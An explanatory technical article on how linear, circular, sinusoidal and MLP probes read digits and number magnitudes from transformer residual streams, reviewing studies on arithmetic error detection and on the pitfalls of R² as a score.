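# Linear and nonlinear probes for reading numerical results from transformer residual streams

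## What does a probe read from a residual stream?

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from the internal activations of a larger one. The larger model is usually a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Researchers run the transformer on a set of texts, save the vectors it computes, and fit the probe to those vectors without changing the transformer. If the probe predicts the quantity well on texts outside its training set, the vectors contained information about it. Arithmetic suits this method because every sum has one right answer and a script can generate as many sums as needed. However, a probe that fits a straight line to a model's activations can miss the answer to a sum that other probes recover from the same activations.

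Probing is older than large language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block. Since no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, Alain and Bengio explained the drop by arguing that a probe measures how usable the information is. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside its raw bytes. Similarly, the text "327+471=" already determines the answer, 798, so a probe tests whether the answer is in a form that this particular probe can read.

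### The vector at the equals sign

Take that prompt. The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each one, the token's embedding. From then on it keeps one vector per token position and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. After layer l, the vector at a given position is therefore

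h = embedding + everything that layers 1 to l have added at that position.

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream through weighted sums of the coordinates. A hidden state is a vector with hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate has a special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and the model's weights along with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Probes therefore work with directions, that is, with weighted sums over all coordinates. Information stays in the stream until some layer removes it, so one hidden state can hold the operands, partial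 results and much else at once.

At each position, the model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state, and attention can only use information from that position and earlier ones. At "=", both operands have already appeared and the next token has to begin the answer, so the final hidden state there must determine what the model outputs next. That is why Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, took the hidden state at "=" from each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B IT, a small instruction-tuned model, and trained a separate set of probes for each layer.

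How much of the result the vector at the equals sign must determine depends on how the model tokenises numbers. Llama 3 has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it receives the prompt as four tokens and must produce 798 in one step. Gemma and Mistral 7B use one token per digit, so Gemma receives eight tokens and must next produce only the hundreds digit, "7". The tens digit follows a step later, at a new position with a new hidden state. Sun and colleagues therefore used the hundreds digit as the label for their probes. They also chose it because Gemma got 3,329 of 319,972 such sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those.

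Even Llama 3 splits a number as long as 471798 into two tokens. The second token alone does not determine the number, so attention has to bring information about the first token to the second token's position. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, therefore read multi-token numbers from the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, likewise used the last token and left the earliest layers out of their averages.

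These last two studies gave the models plain numbers, with no sum to compute. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) probed the embeddings of number tokens, before any layer has run. Decoding a number in the prompt is a different task from decoding a result the model has to compute, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

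### Five probes

Write h for the hidden state and w·h for a weighted sum of its coordinates.

The linear regression probe outputs one number:

ŷ = w·h + b.

Least squares sets the weights, usually with a penalty on large ones (ridge regression), and rounding turns the output into a digit or an integer. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) trains probes to predict log₂ of the number instead of the number itself, for numerical stability, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same label with ridge regression. A fixed error in the logarithm is a fixed percentage error in the number, so exact recovery gets harder as numbers grow. To round to the correct integer, the predicted logarithm can be off by about 0.09 when the number is 8, but only by about 0.0009 when it is 798.

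The linear classifier probe has one weighted sum per class and picks the largest:

ŷ = the class i for which wᵢ·h + bᵢ is greatest.

A classification probe for digits has ten weight vectors, one for each digit. It treats the digits as unordered classes, so the fit does not use the fact that 7 lies between 6 and 8.

The circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as a point on a plane, and reads the label from the angle θ of that point:

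θ = angle of the point (u·h, v·h), and ŷ = 10θ/2π.

Each digit corresponds to a direction, 36 degrees from the next, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 9 is next to 0. Levy and Geva trained u and v by least squares to match the digit's point on the circle. Sun and colleagues compared ŷ with the digit directly, so an output of 9.9 for the digit 0 counts as a huge error although the angle is nearly right. This hardly matters in their data, because two three-digit numbers never add up to less than 200 and the digits run from 2 to 9.

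The sinusoidal probe, which Kadlčík and colleagues introduced, gives every candidate number n a score and picks the highest:

score(n) = (A sₙ)·(B h).

Here sₙ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at several frequencies, and A and B are learned matrices that map sₙ and the hidden state into a shared 100-dimensional space. Another version uses the binary digits of n instead of the sines and cosines.

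The MLP probe puts a layer of artificial neurons in between:

ŷ = the class with the greatest entry in W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which lets a probe form curved boundaries between classes and combine features in ways that no weighted sum can. Sun and colleagues used a probe with 512 hidden neurons.

Two choices go into each of these designs: the function applied to the hidden state, and the label that function must predict.

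| Probe | Function of the hidden state | Typical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | one weighted sum | the value, its logarithm, or a digit |
| Linear classifier | one weighted sum per class, largest wins | a digit, or the remainder on division by T |
| Circular | two weighted sums, then an angle | a digit, or the remainder on division by T |
| Sinusoidal | 100 weighted sums, matched against each candidate's waves | the whole number |
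| MLP | weighted sums, ReLU, then one weighted sum per class | a digit |

A researcher can change a probe's function or its label while keeping the other fixed. Levy and Geva kept the circular function and changed only the label, writing the same numbers in bases 2 to 14, in base 1000, and in base 2000, where every number in their data is a single digit. The probes' accuracy depended heavily on the base.

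### What "linear" refers to

People often file the circular probe under nonlinear methods, since an angle is not a weighted sum. But everything it learns is a linear projection onto a plane. Rounding the angle to the nearest digit amounts to choosing the digit k with the largest value of

cos(36k°)(u·h) + sin(36k°)(v·h),

and Fu and colleagues define their circular probe in essentially this way. Collect the terms and the expression is a single weighted sum wₖ·h, with wₖ = cos(36k°)u + sin(36k°)v. So the circular probe is a linear classifier whose ten weight vectors have to lie evenly spaced in one plane, and whatever digit it reads correctly, some linear classifier reads correctly as well. The sinusoidal probe's score is also a weighted sum of h for each n, and Kadlčík and colleagues do count it among the linear classifiers. Even a rounded regression fits the pattern: the integer nearest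 to ŷ is the k with the largest kŷ − k²/2, which gives weight vectors that all point along one line. Of the five, only the MLP probe leaves the family.

"Linear versus nonlinear" therefore combines two questions: whether the probe must transform the hidden state nonlinearly to separate the classes, and whether the labels lie in order along a straight line, which only the regression probe requires. Suppose ten digits sit evenly on a perfect circle and nothing else varies. The best linear regression still accounts for 63% of the variance in the digits, but it outputs about 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and about 7.1 for both 6 and 8. After rounding, it gets at most one digit right, the 4, whose output of 3.5 rounds up. A linear classifier gets all ten right because the points are the corners of a regular polygon, and a straight line can separate each corner from the rest.

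Another reason to consider a linear classifier is that the model itself ends with one. Its last step, the unembedding, scores each token in the vocabulary by a weighted sum of the final hidden state (after a rescaling). If the model always picks its most likely token, it outputs the one with the highest score, so a linear classifier is guaranteed to be able to read the digit that Gemma is about to output from the last layer. This guarantee does not apply to linear regression or to earlier layers, where the MLPs can use information that no single weighted sum exposes.

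In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the linear unembedding with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some runs with other random seeds, the number representations formed a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Although this is a toy model, it shows that a network can hold a usable answer that a linear probe largely misses.

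Much of the interest in linear probes comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or English, as directions in their representation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, after finding that researchers had meant at least three different things by it. Later papers have divided it further. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates storing features linearly from recovering them linearly, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

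### Scoring a probe

For regression probes the usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the labels from their mean).

R² measures how close a probe's guesses are to the true values. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. R² is the wrong measure for arithmetic because it rewards guesses that are close but not exact. The numbers from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of about 289, so a probe with an R² of 0.99 still has a typical error of about 29. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the probe's output gives the exact number only about once in seventy tries. Exact accuracy, the share of cases in which the decoded number or digit is exactly right, counts these near misses as errors.

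Exact accuracy needs a chance level beside it. Blind guessing is right half the time for odd or even, a tenth of the time for a units digit and once in a thousand for a number below 1000. Fu and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's κ, which for classes of equal size is

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

An accuracy of 55% gives κ = 0.10 on odd or even and κ = 0.50 on the units digit.

All of these scores mean little when computed on the probe's training data. In the 300-million-parameter models that Fu and colleagues trained, each vector has 1,024 coordinates and there are only 1,000 single-token numbers to classify, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training numbers, even a random one. Held-out data is needed to distinguish a real pattern from such a fit, and held-out tests vary considerably in difficulty.

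Sun and colleagues randomly split 800 sums, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. The test sums were new to the probe, but all eight hundreds digits had appeared in training about equally often, so a probe that always predicted the same digit would score about 12.5%. Levy and Geva split by number, using 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing, so their probes were tested on new numbers made up of digits that had appeared in training.

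Kadlčík and colleagues set the hardest of these tests. A model has exactly one embedding for the token 42, so if that number is in the test set, the probe has no training example with its label. An ordinary linear classifier, which has a separate weight vector for every number, must fail on 42 because it has no training data from which to learn that number's vector. The sinusoidal probe can still compute a score for 42, because the sines and cosines of 42 come from a formula. Kadlčík and colleagues held out a twentieth of the numbers at a time and made the probe choose among all the number tokens, including those seen in training. As a check, they also ran the probes on random vectors and on the real embeddings in shuffled order, and accuracy was zero in both cases.

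## What happened when different probes were tried on the same sums?

Sun and colleagues trained four of these five probes to predict the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum from Gemma's hidden state at the equals sign. Linear regression did badly at all 26 layers. The circular probe, the linear classifier and the MLP probe all improved with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers.

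In this first experiment, the label was the digit Gemma was about to output, right or wrong. Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong, so in a random sample its output would almost always match the correct digit, making it impossible to tell which one a probe had learned to read. Sun and colleagues therefore chose 800 sums of which Gemma got about half wrong. Only 240 were in the test set, so sampling error alone can move a score of 92% by three or four points either way, and the order of the three successful probes means little.

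These three probes did about as well when Sun and colleagues mixed 800 subtractions with 800 additions, allowed operands up to 99,999, or replaced Gemma with Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different tokeniser. They also probed the steps of word problems. They selected addition-only questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They then put in new three-digit numbers and had Gemma write each step as an equation. In the hardest test, they applied probes trained on bare sums to steps that Gemma wrote in its own words. The scores for these free-form steps come from each probe's best layer.

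| Probe | Three-digit sums, model's digit | GSM8K equations, model's digit | Free-form steps, model's digit | Free-form steps, correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | low at every layer | low | 3% | 5% |
| Linear classifier | about 92% | about 92% | 87% | 64% |
| Circular | about 92% | about 85% | 66% | 49% |
| MLP | about 92% | about 92% | 85% | 69% |

The MLP probe, the only truly nonlinear one, had no clear advantage on the model's own digit, so weighted sums are enough to separate the digits. The first row reflects a failure to line up all the digits in order on a single scale, which doesn't mean that Gemma stores them nonlinearly. A caption in the paper describes the probes that passed 90% on the GSM8K equations as non-linear, although one of the two was the linear classifier.

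### The classifier built into the model

The unembedding guarantees that a linear classifier can read Gemma's next digit at the last layer, provided that the rescaling just before it does not change which score is largest. Gemma's rescaling is RMS normalisation. It divides every coordinate of the final hidden state h by the same number r, the root mean square of all the coordinates, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor from a fixed list g. Each token i then gets the score

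sᵢ = eᵢ·(g ⊙ h) / r = (1/r)(g ⊙ eᵢ)·h,

where eᵢ is the token's unembedding vector and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The value of r differs from one hidden state to the next, but for any given hidden state it is positive and the same for every token, so dividing by it cannot change which score is largest. Gemma has one more step, which the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024) describes in *Gemma 2*: it replaces each score s with 30·tanh(s/30), which keeps all scores between −30 and 30. Since this function always rises with s, it preserves the order too.

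The vectors wᵢ = g ⊙ eᵢ therefore serve as this classifier's weights without any training. The last layer's score of 92% is low because a perfect set of weights exists and training on 560 sums did not find it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, came closer to 100% with Qwen3-4B, which also uses one token per digit. They built 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and took the final hidden state just before the model produces the fifth digit of the answer. A linear classifier read the model's digit correctly in 98.8% of cases. Wen and colleagues describe this probe as effectively mimicking the unembedding matrix. The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to the larger data set alone, but the gap between Sun and colleagues' 92% and the attainable 100% suggests that their probes had too little data.

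The linear classifier did about as well a few layers earlier, and it could also find the correct answer when Gemma's output was wrong. Both results are findings about Gemma that the guarantee does not explain.

### Digits on a circle

Sun and colleagues turned to the circular probe after plotting the hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most. The digits overlapped at layer 15 but formed separate clusters in a rough ring at layer 25. Linear regression works poorly on a ring, as the earlier example of ten digits on a circle showed.

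Put digit k on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 36k degrees, so that its coordinates are cos(36k°) and sin(36k°). Over the ten digits, both coordinates average zero and they are uncorrelated, so least squares can set each weight separately. The weight for the cosine is

(2/10) × the sum of k·cos(36k°) over all ten digits = −1,

and the same formula with sines gives −3.08. The best regression is therefore

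ŷ = 4.5 − cos(36k°) − 3.08 sin(36k°).

The variance of these outputs is (1² + 3.08²)/2 = 5.24, and the variance of the digits is 8.25, which gives the R² of 0.63 mentioned earlier. The outputs are:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

Only 4 and 5 can be read correctly, and each only if a tie is rounded to that digit. Digits share outputs in pairs because a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along one direction, and a line across a circle at a given distance generally meets it at two points.

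The circular probe's ten weighted sums avoid this. On this circle, the score for digit j is cos(36°(k − j)), where k is the correct digit. This is 1 for the correct digit and at most 0.81 for any other.

However, the hundreds digits in Sun and colleagues' data run only from 2 to 9, which changes the calculation. If these eight digits keep their places on the circle, R² rises to 0.89, and the outputs for 3, 5, 6 and 8 (2.7, 4.6, 6.4 and 8.3) round to the correct digit. If they instead spread evenly around the circle, R² is 0.65 and two digits come out right, or three if a tie rounds the right way. A regression that found this circle would therefore be 25% to 50% accurate, compared with 12.5% for always guessing the same digit. Noise in the hidden states would lower its accuracy, because even the correct outputs are off by up to 0.4 before rounding.

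Arranging the digits in a circle explains why a regression would confuse them, but something else probably made the regression probe in Sun and colleagues' study fail so completely. They report that it recovered no meaningful information at any layer. A regression can use any direction in which digits such as 3 and 5 differ, not only the plane of the circle. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found that the two directions of greatest variance accounted for only about 18% of the total variance in the final hidden states. They also found that 0 and 9 lay far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbours.

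### Did the regression have too little data?

The size of the training set is one possible explanation. The probes were trained on 560 sums, while each hidden state in the 2B model has 2,304 coordinates, according to *Gemma 2*. A linear regression with more weights than examples can usually fit the training labels in infinitely many ways, most of which don't work on new sums.

The other probes were trained on the same 560 sums and had more weights to fit: 4,608 for the circular probe, 23,040 for the linear classifier and about 1.2 million for the MLP probe. Their success shows that 560 sums are enough to learn something general about the digit, but they may not be enough for regression. Regression is more fragile because, unlike the linear classifier and the circular probe, it has to get the size of the signal right as well as its direction. When training examples are scarce, the fitted weights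 miss part of the signal in a new hidden state, and the output drifts towards the average label, here 5.5. If half of the signal is lost, a 9 comes out as 7.25 and rounds to 7. Halving all ten of the linear classifier's scores doesn't change which is largest, and halving both of the circular probe's coordinates doesn't change the angle.

A penalty on large weights is the standard remedy for having few examples, but the penalty in this experiment was extremely weak. Sun and colleagues set its strength, λ, to 0.1, following *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, where the probes had 7,200 training problems. In ridge regression, the penalty scales down the fit along each main direction of the data to a fraction

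S / (S + λ)

of its unpenalised size, where S is the sum of the squared distances from the mean along that direction. In Sun and colleagues' plot of layer 25, the hidden states extend to about 60 on either side of zero along the widest direction. With a typical distance of 30, S is 560 × 30² = 504,000, and a λ of 0.1 has no visible effect. The penalty would halve the fit only in directions where the typical distance is about 0.013. If the squared errors were averaged instead of added up, λ would in effect be 560 times larger, but 56 is still tiny beside 504,000. The regression was therefore free to put large weights on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, and where chance patterns in 560 examples are easy to mistake for signal.

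The free-form scores support the same conclusion. If first digits were spread evenly from 1 to 9, a probe that always gave the same digit would be right 11% of the time, but regression scored only 3% and 5%. Outputs that had only drifted towards the average would still have matched some middle digits, so many of regression's outputs must have been far off, perhaps outside the range of digits. Large weights on minor directions could cause such errors when the hidden states come from a new kind of text.

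The paper does not show how much of the failure is due to the data and how much to the geometry. Even the largest data set, the 1,600 queries with subtraction, has fewer examples than the hidden state has coordinates, and Sun and colleagues report only one value of λ for the regression. Training on several thousand sums with a range of λ values would be a simple test, and Gemma's outputs for almost 320,000 sums were already available for it.

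Regression can work on final hidden states when the label suits it. Wen and colleagues also trained a regression probe to predict the carry potential, their term for the amount that the columns to the right contribute to the current column. Rounding this amount down gives the carry, so a carry potential of 1.51 means a carry of 1. The probe's output, rounded down, gave the correct carry in 92.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for a linear classifier trained on the carry itself. Regression was less accurate here too, but by about five points, on a quantity that increases steadily and has only three whole-number values to tell apart.

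### The correct answer behind a wrong output

Sun and colleagues then kept the same sums and hidden states but changed the label to the digit Gemma should have output. The circular, MLP and linear classifier probes again exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers.

This result is stronger than it may seem, because Gemma got about half of the sums wrong. A probe that could read only Gemma's own output would also get those sums wrong and score about 50%. A probe with 90% overall accuracy must be right on at least 80% of them, even if it makes no mistakes on the sums Gemma gets right.

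Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that Gemma's hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the result than a clean copy of the correct answer. On their account, the probe learns to refine this information, while the model's own output step fails to decode it fully. They also give evidence that the probe does not work mainly by reading the two operands and adding them itself.

Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In Qwen3-4B, a linear classifier read the correct digit in 94.9% of cases, and it read the digit the model output about four points more often. Most of the model's errors were off by one, and they occurred mainly when the hidden state lay between the clusters of two neighbouring digits. A state between the 4s and the 5s can lead the model to output a 5 while still containing evidence for a 4, but the correct digit is harder to read because the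 state has moved towards the wrong cluster.

The same thing happens outside arithmetic. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the model had to choose among about 50 candidate answers. On one version of the task, when the model chose a wrong answer, a linear probe on the final hidden state found the correct one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

### From reading digits to detecting errors

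If one probe reads what the model will output and another reads the correct answer, a disagreement between them suggests that the model is about to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues built three error detectors this way, using pairs of circular probes, linear classifiers or MLP probes. They trained two more to predict directly whether the output was correct: a single MLP and a joint circular detector, which passes the difference between two learned angles through a sigmoid function. Most of the five scored above 90% in the late layers. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. The number of solved examples in the prompt made little difference. The best detector scored 94.6% with none, 95.8% with one and 95.4% with two.

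These scores come from data in which errors are about fifty times as common as in Gemma's ordinary output. If a detector were right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums, and Gemma made its usual one error per hundred sums, the detector would raise about five false alarms for every real error it caught.

In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues' single linear classifier scored only 82.4% at predicting correctness, well below their scores for the model's digit and the correct digit. They attribute this to the lack of any sharp boundary between correct and incorrect states. Comparing the outputs of two linear classifiers avoids this problem, because each classifier only has to identify a digit. A nonlinear probe does not always help, though. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested probes on whole worked solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. A linear classifier scored 0.955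 at telling wrong solutions from right ones, and a two-layer MLP scored 0.944. These scores are the probability that the probe rates a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. With a sample of only 100, the difference is too small to favour either probe.

The most useful property of Sun and colleagues' detectors is that they transfer. Trained only on bare three-digit sums, they reached about 85% on the GSM8K equations, nearly as much as detectors trained on those equations. This also removes a doubt about the GSM8K data. Sun and colleagues sampled the first wrong equation in each response, or the first equation if all were correct. Correct examples therefore always came from the start of a solution, while errors could come from later steps, and a detector trained on these examples might have learned to recognise an equation's position. The transferred detectors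 could not have learned this from bare sums. On the free-form steps, the best detector reached only 72%, still well above 50%.

Finally, Sun and colleagues used a detector to prompt Gemma to correct its own errors. They applied the single MLP at layer 25 to 685 GSM8K steps, and it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the equation. With the best wording, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. When told that the step was definitely wrong, Gemma corrected only 9% of the errors and made one correct step wrong.

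The method barely worked on longer sums. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B with three ten-digit numbers, it corrected 0.08% of the errors. When they instead replaced the model's digit with the one that a probe for the correct answer read from the hidden state, they corrected 31.7%. This also made some correct digits wrong, but accuracy per digit rose from 86.3% to 89.1%.

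## How precisely can a number's value be read along a straight line?

Linear regression could not read the hundreds digit of a sum, but the size of a whole number is a fairer test for it, because sizes have a natural order and a model may have a direction along which they increase. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* looks for such a direction in LLaMA-2 7B and 13B and Mistral-7B. Zhu, Dai and Sui wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", where both numbers had the same length, with 1,000 questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. At every layer, they trained ridge regression probes on four fifths of the questions. Two probes predicted the operands, each from the hidden state at that operand's last digit, and a third predicted the model's upcoming answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

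At every layer, including the first, R² was high and the probes' outputs correlated strongly with the labels. But fewer than half of the outputs at any layer came within 1% of the true number. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might encode numbers either nonlinearly or imprecisely. To test the first explanation, they trained an MLP probe with 256 hidden neurons on the same labels. It had no clear advantage, and they concluded that the models encode values linearly, or nearly so. They also warned that the probes only approximate the encoded numbers and that calculating with the outputs would give wrong results. A later section covers their interventions, which address whether the models use these values.

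Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on base-2 logarithms, so "linearly" here means that each doubling of the number counts as one step along the line. They never trained a probe on the raw value, although Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, cites the experiment as evidence for a linear scale over a logarithmic one.

### What the number of digits gives away

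A high R² is easy to reach on this data set. The logarithm of a two-digit number is about 5.6 on average, and each further digit adds log₂10, or 3.32. With nine equally common lengths, the differences between lengths alone produce a variance of

3.32² × (9² − 1)/12 = 73.6.

Zhu and colleagues picked numbers at random within each length, and for numbers that lie evenly between one power of ten and the next, the logarithm has a variance of only 0.72. Suppose a probe knows how many digits a number has and nothing else. Its best strategy is to output the average logarithm for that length, which amounts to guessing about 475 for every three-digit number. It would score

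R² = 73.6 / (73.6 + 0.72) = 0.990.

Its typical error (one standard deviation) would be 0.85, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8. Coming within 1% requires an error below about 0.014, and this probe would manage that for only one number in a hundred. The same calculation shows how much the leading digits would add:

| What the probe knows | R² | Typical error | Outputs within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
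| Length | 0.990 | a factor of 1.8 | 1% |
| Length and first digit | 0.9998 | 9% | 11% |
| Length and first two digits | 0.999998 | 0.9% | 82% |

These figures are calculated as if the numbers were continuous, which is slightly inaccurate for the shortest ones. Operand length would predict the models' answers with an even higher R², about 0.996 if the answers are roughly correct, because the sum of two random numbers varies less relative to its size than either number does.

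R² therefore barely distinguishes a probe that recovers only a number's length from one that also recovers its first two digits. The share of outputs within 1% of the true value distinguishes them clearly, and by this measure the tested probes did worse than a guess based only on the length and first two digits. The 1% margin is also generous, since for 798 it accepts any whole number from 791 to 805.

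Zhu and colleagues' plots suggest that a number's length accounts for most of the R² in the earliest layers. At layer 0 of LLaMA-2-7B, the first layer after the embeddings, the probe's outputs for numbers of the same length formed horizontal bands. A probe that reads only length would produce such bands because it would give the same output for every number of a given length. At layer 10 the outputs were very close to the true values, and at layer 30 they were noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and refines the estimate in later layers.

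To control for length, Zhu and colleagues generated a random third number for each question, with the same number of digits as the two operands, and trained probes to predict it. The hidden states contain no information about this number except its length, so the probes' errors measure how well a number can be predicted from length alone. The probes for the real operands had consistently smaller errors, which means that the hidden states contain information about the operands beyond their length. When they tried to read the second operand before it had appeared in the prompt, the probes did about as well as they did on the random number.

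Another of their experiments held length constant by using only eight-digit numbers. At each digit, the probe predicted the value of the digits so far, for instance 123 at the "3" of 12345678. R² stayed about the same across positions, but the share of outputs within 1% fell as the digits accumulated. It fell less in Mistral-7B, which is also the best of the three models at addition.

### Why the MLP probe had little to gain

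The linear and MLP probes can score almost the same even when a model stores a number in a form that has no direction for size, so comparing their scores can miss a nonlinear code. The comparison assumes that such a code would give the MLP an advantage.

Imagine a hidden state that contains the length of the number and its digits in order from the left, with a separate direction for each digit in each place. The 7 in first place is then no closer to the 8 than to the 2. A linear regression can still learn how much each digit in each place adds to the logarithm on average:

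ŷ = term for the length + term for the first digit + term for the second digit + …

This sum is slightly wrong because the effect of the second digit depends on the first. Changing the second digit from 0 to 9 nearly doubles a number that starts with 10 but adds only 10% to one that starts with 90. With the best possible terms, the typical error is about 5%, R² is above 0.9999, and roughly a quarter of the outputs come within 1%. A pure digit code would therefore produce what Zhu and colleagues observed, a high R² with fewer than half of the outputs within 1%.

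An MLP can learn how the first and second digits interact, so in principle it could remove this error. But doing so would barely reduce its training loss, because the linear regression's remaining squared error averages only about 0.005, on labels with a variance of 74. The later digits affect the loss even less, since changing the units digit of a ten-digit number shifts the logarithm by about a hundred-millionth at most. The MLP also had about a million weights to fit with 7,200 training questions. If the hidden states contained a clean digit code and the MLP had learned to use it, far more than a quarter of its outputs should have come within 1%. The tie is therefore some evidence against a clean digit code at that position, but a poorly trained MLP would explain it equally well. Training a probe to predict the digits themselves is a more direct test.

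Zhu and colleagues suggested that models might use something close to a linear projection but not identical to it, such as a floating-point system, which stores a number's leading digits and order of magnitude separately. Levy and Geva argue that models represent numbers by their digits, because models' wrong answers are often far from the correct one in value but differ from it in few digits. A model that represented only a number's size should mostly give wrong answers close to the correct value. The sinusoidal probe, covered in the next section, also recovers numbers much more exactly than a regression on the logarithm does.

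The probes themselves may have caused part of the error. When least squares has n training examples and p weights to fit, its squared error on new examples is larger than that of the best possible weights by a factor of roughly

n / (n − p).

With 7,200 questions and the 4,096 coordinates of LLaMA-2-7B, this factor is 2.3, assuming the ridge penalty was too weak to matter. The typical error is then about 1.5 times as large as necessary. If the errors are normally distributed, this would reduce the share of predictions within 1% from 58% to 40%. For LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 coordinates, the factor is 3.5. This larger factor may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues could read numbers no better from the 13B model than from the 7B model.

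### Other notations and real texts

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner applied the same method to numbers in two notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². Their best probe for Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. The numbers tested had 2 to 9 digits, and length alone would give an R² of about 0.988, so the probe read more than the length. Length was also easy to read in scientific notation, where the last token is the exponent. A median error of 2.3% means that fewer than half of the outputs were within 1% of the true value, which agrees with the earlier result.

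This probe was trained on both notations. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on one and tested it on the other, R² dropped to 0.56 one way and 0.34 the other way. Both scores are far below 0.988, so the probes no longer captured even the number of digits. Some direction in Mistral-7B works for both notations, but training on one notation does not find it.

They also probed numbers in scientific papers, where R² was only 0.51 although the median error was 19%. A probe that predicted Zhu and colleagues' numbers from their length alone would have a median error of 58%, but its R² would be 0.99 because those numbers range so widely, from 10 to ten billion.

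A precision of a few per cent is too low for many comparisons. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the regression outputs identified the larger one no better than chance. Yet the models always answered correctly when asked which of two numbers in the same notation was larger. They must therefore have access to more exact information than the regression recovers, though it may not all be in a single hidden state, since attention can reach every digit in the prompt.

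### Magnitudes that length cannot explain

String length alone can produce what looks like a number line, to a degree that varies by model. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether numbers lie in order of size along the single direction in which hidden states vary most. It repeated the test with random letter strings of matching lengths, ranked by reading each string as a base-26 number. In Mistral-7B, the rank correlation was 0.96 for numbers and 0.89 for letters. In Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, it was 0.94 and 0.89. Length seems to account for most of the ordering in these two models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation was 0.97 for numbers but only 0.45 for letters.

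Cacioli compared the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Differences in the numbers' logarithms accounted for 55–63% of the variation in these distances, and differences in digit count for 8–15%. This is evidence that hidden states carry readable information about a number's magnitude beyond its digit count, although Cacioli notes that the distances do not show that the model stores the logarithm as a single quantity. He also trained a ridge regression probe that reached an R² of 1.0 at every layer, but he calls that fit degenerate because the probe had 4,096 weights for only 26 numbers.

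Birth years avoid the length problem because nearly all of them have four digits. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and took the hidden state at the end of the name. The prompt contains no year, so the model has to recall it. They used partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first finds the few directions most closely related to the label. With seven directions, the regression predicted the model's answers with an R² of 0.91. It failed when they shuffled the answers or replaced the hidden states with random vectors.

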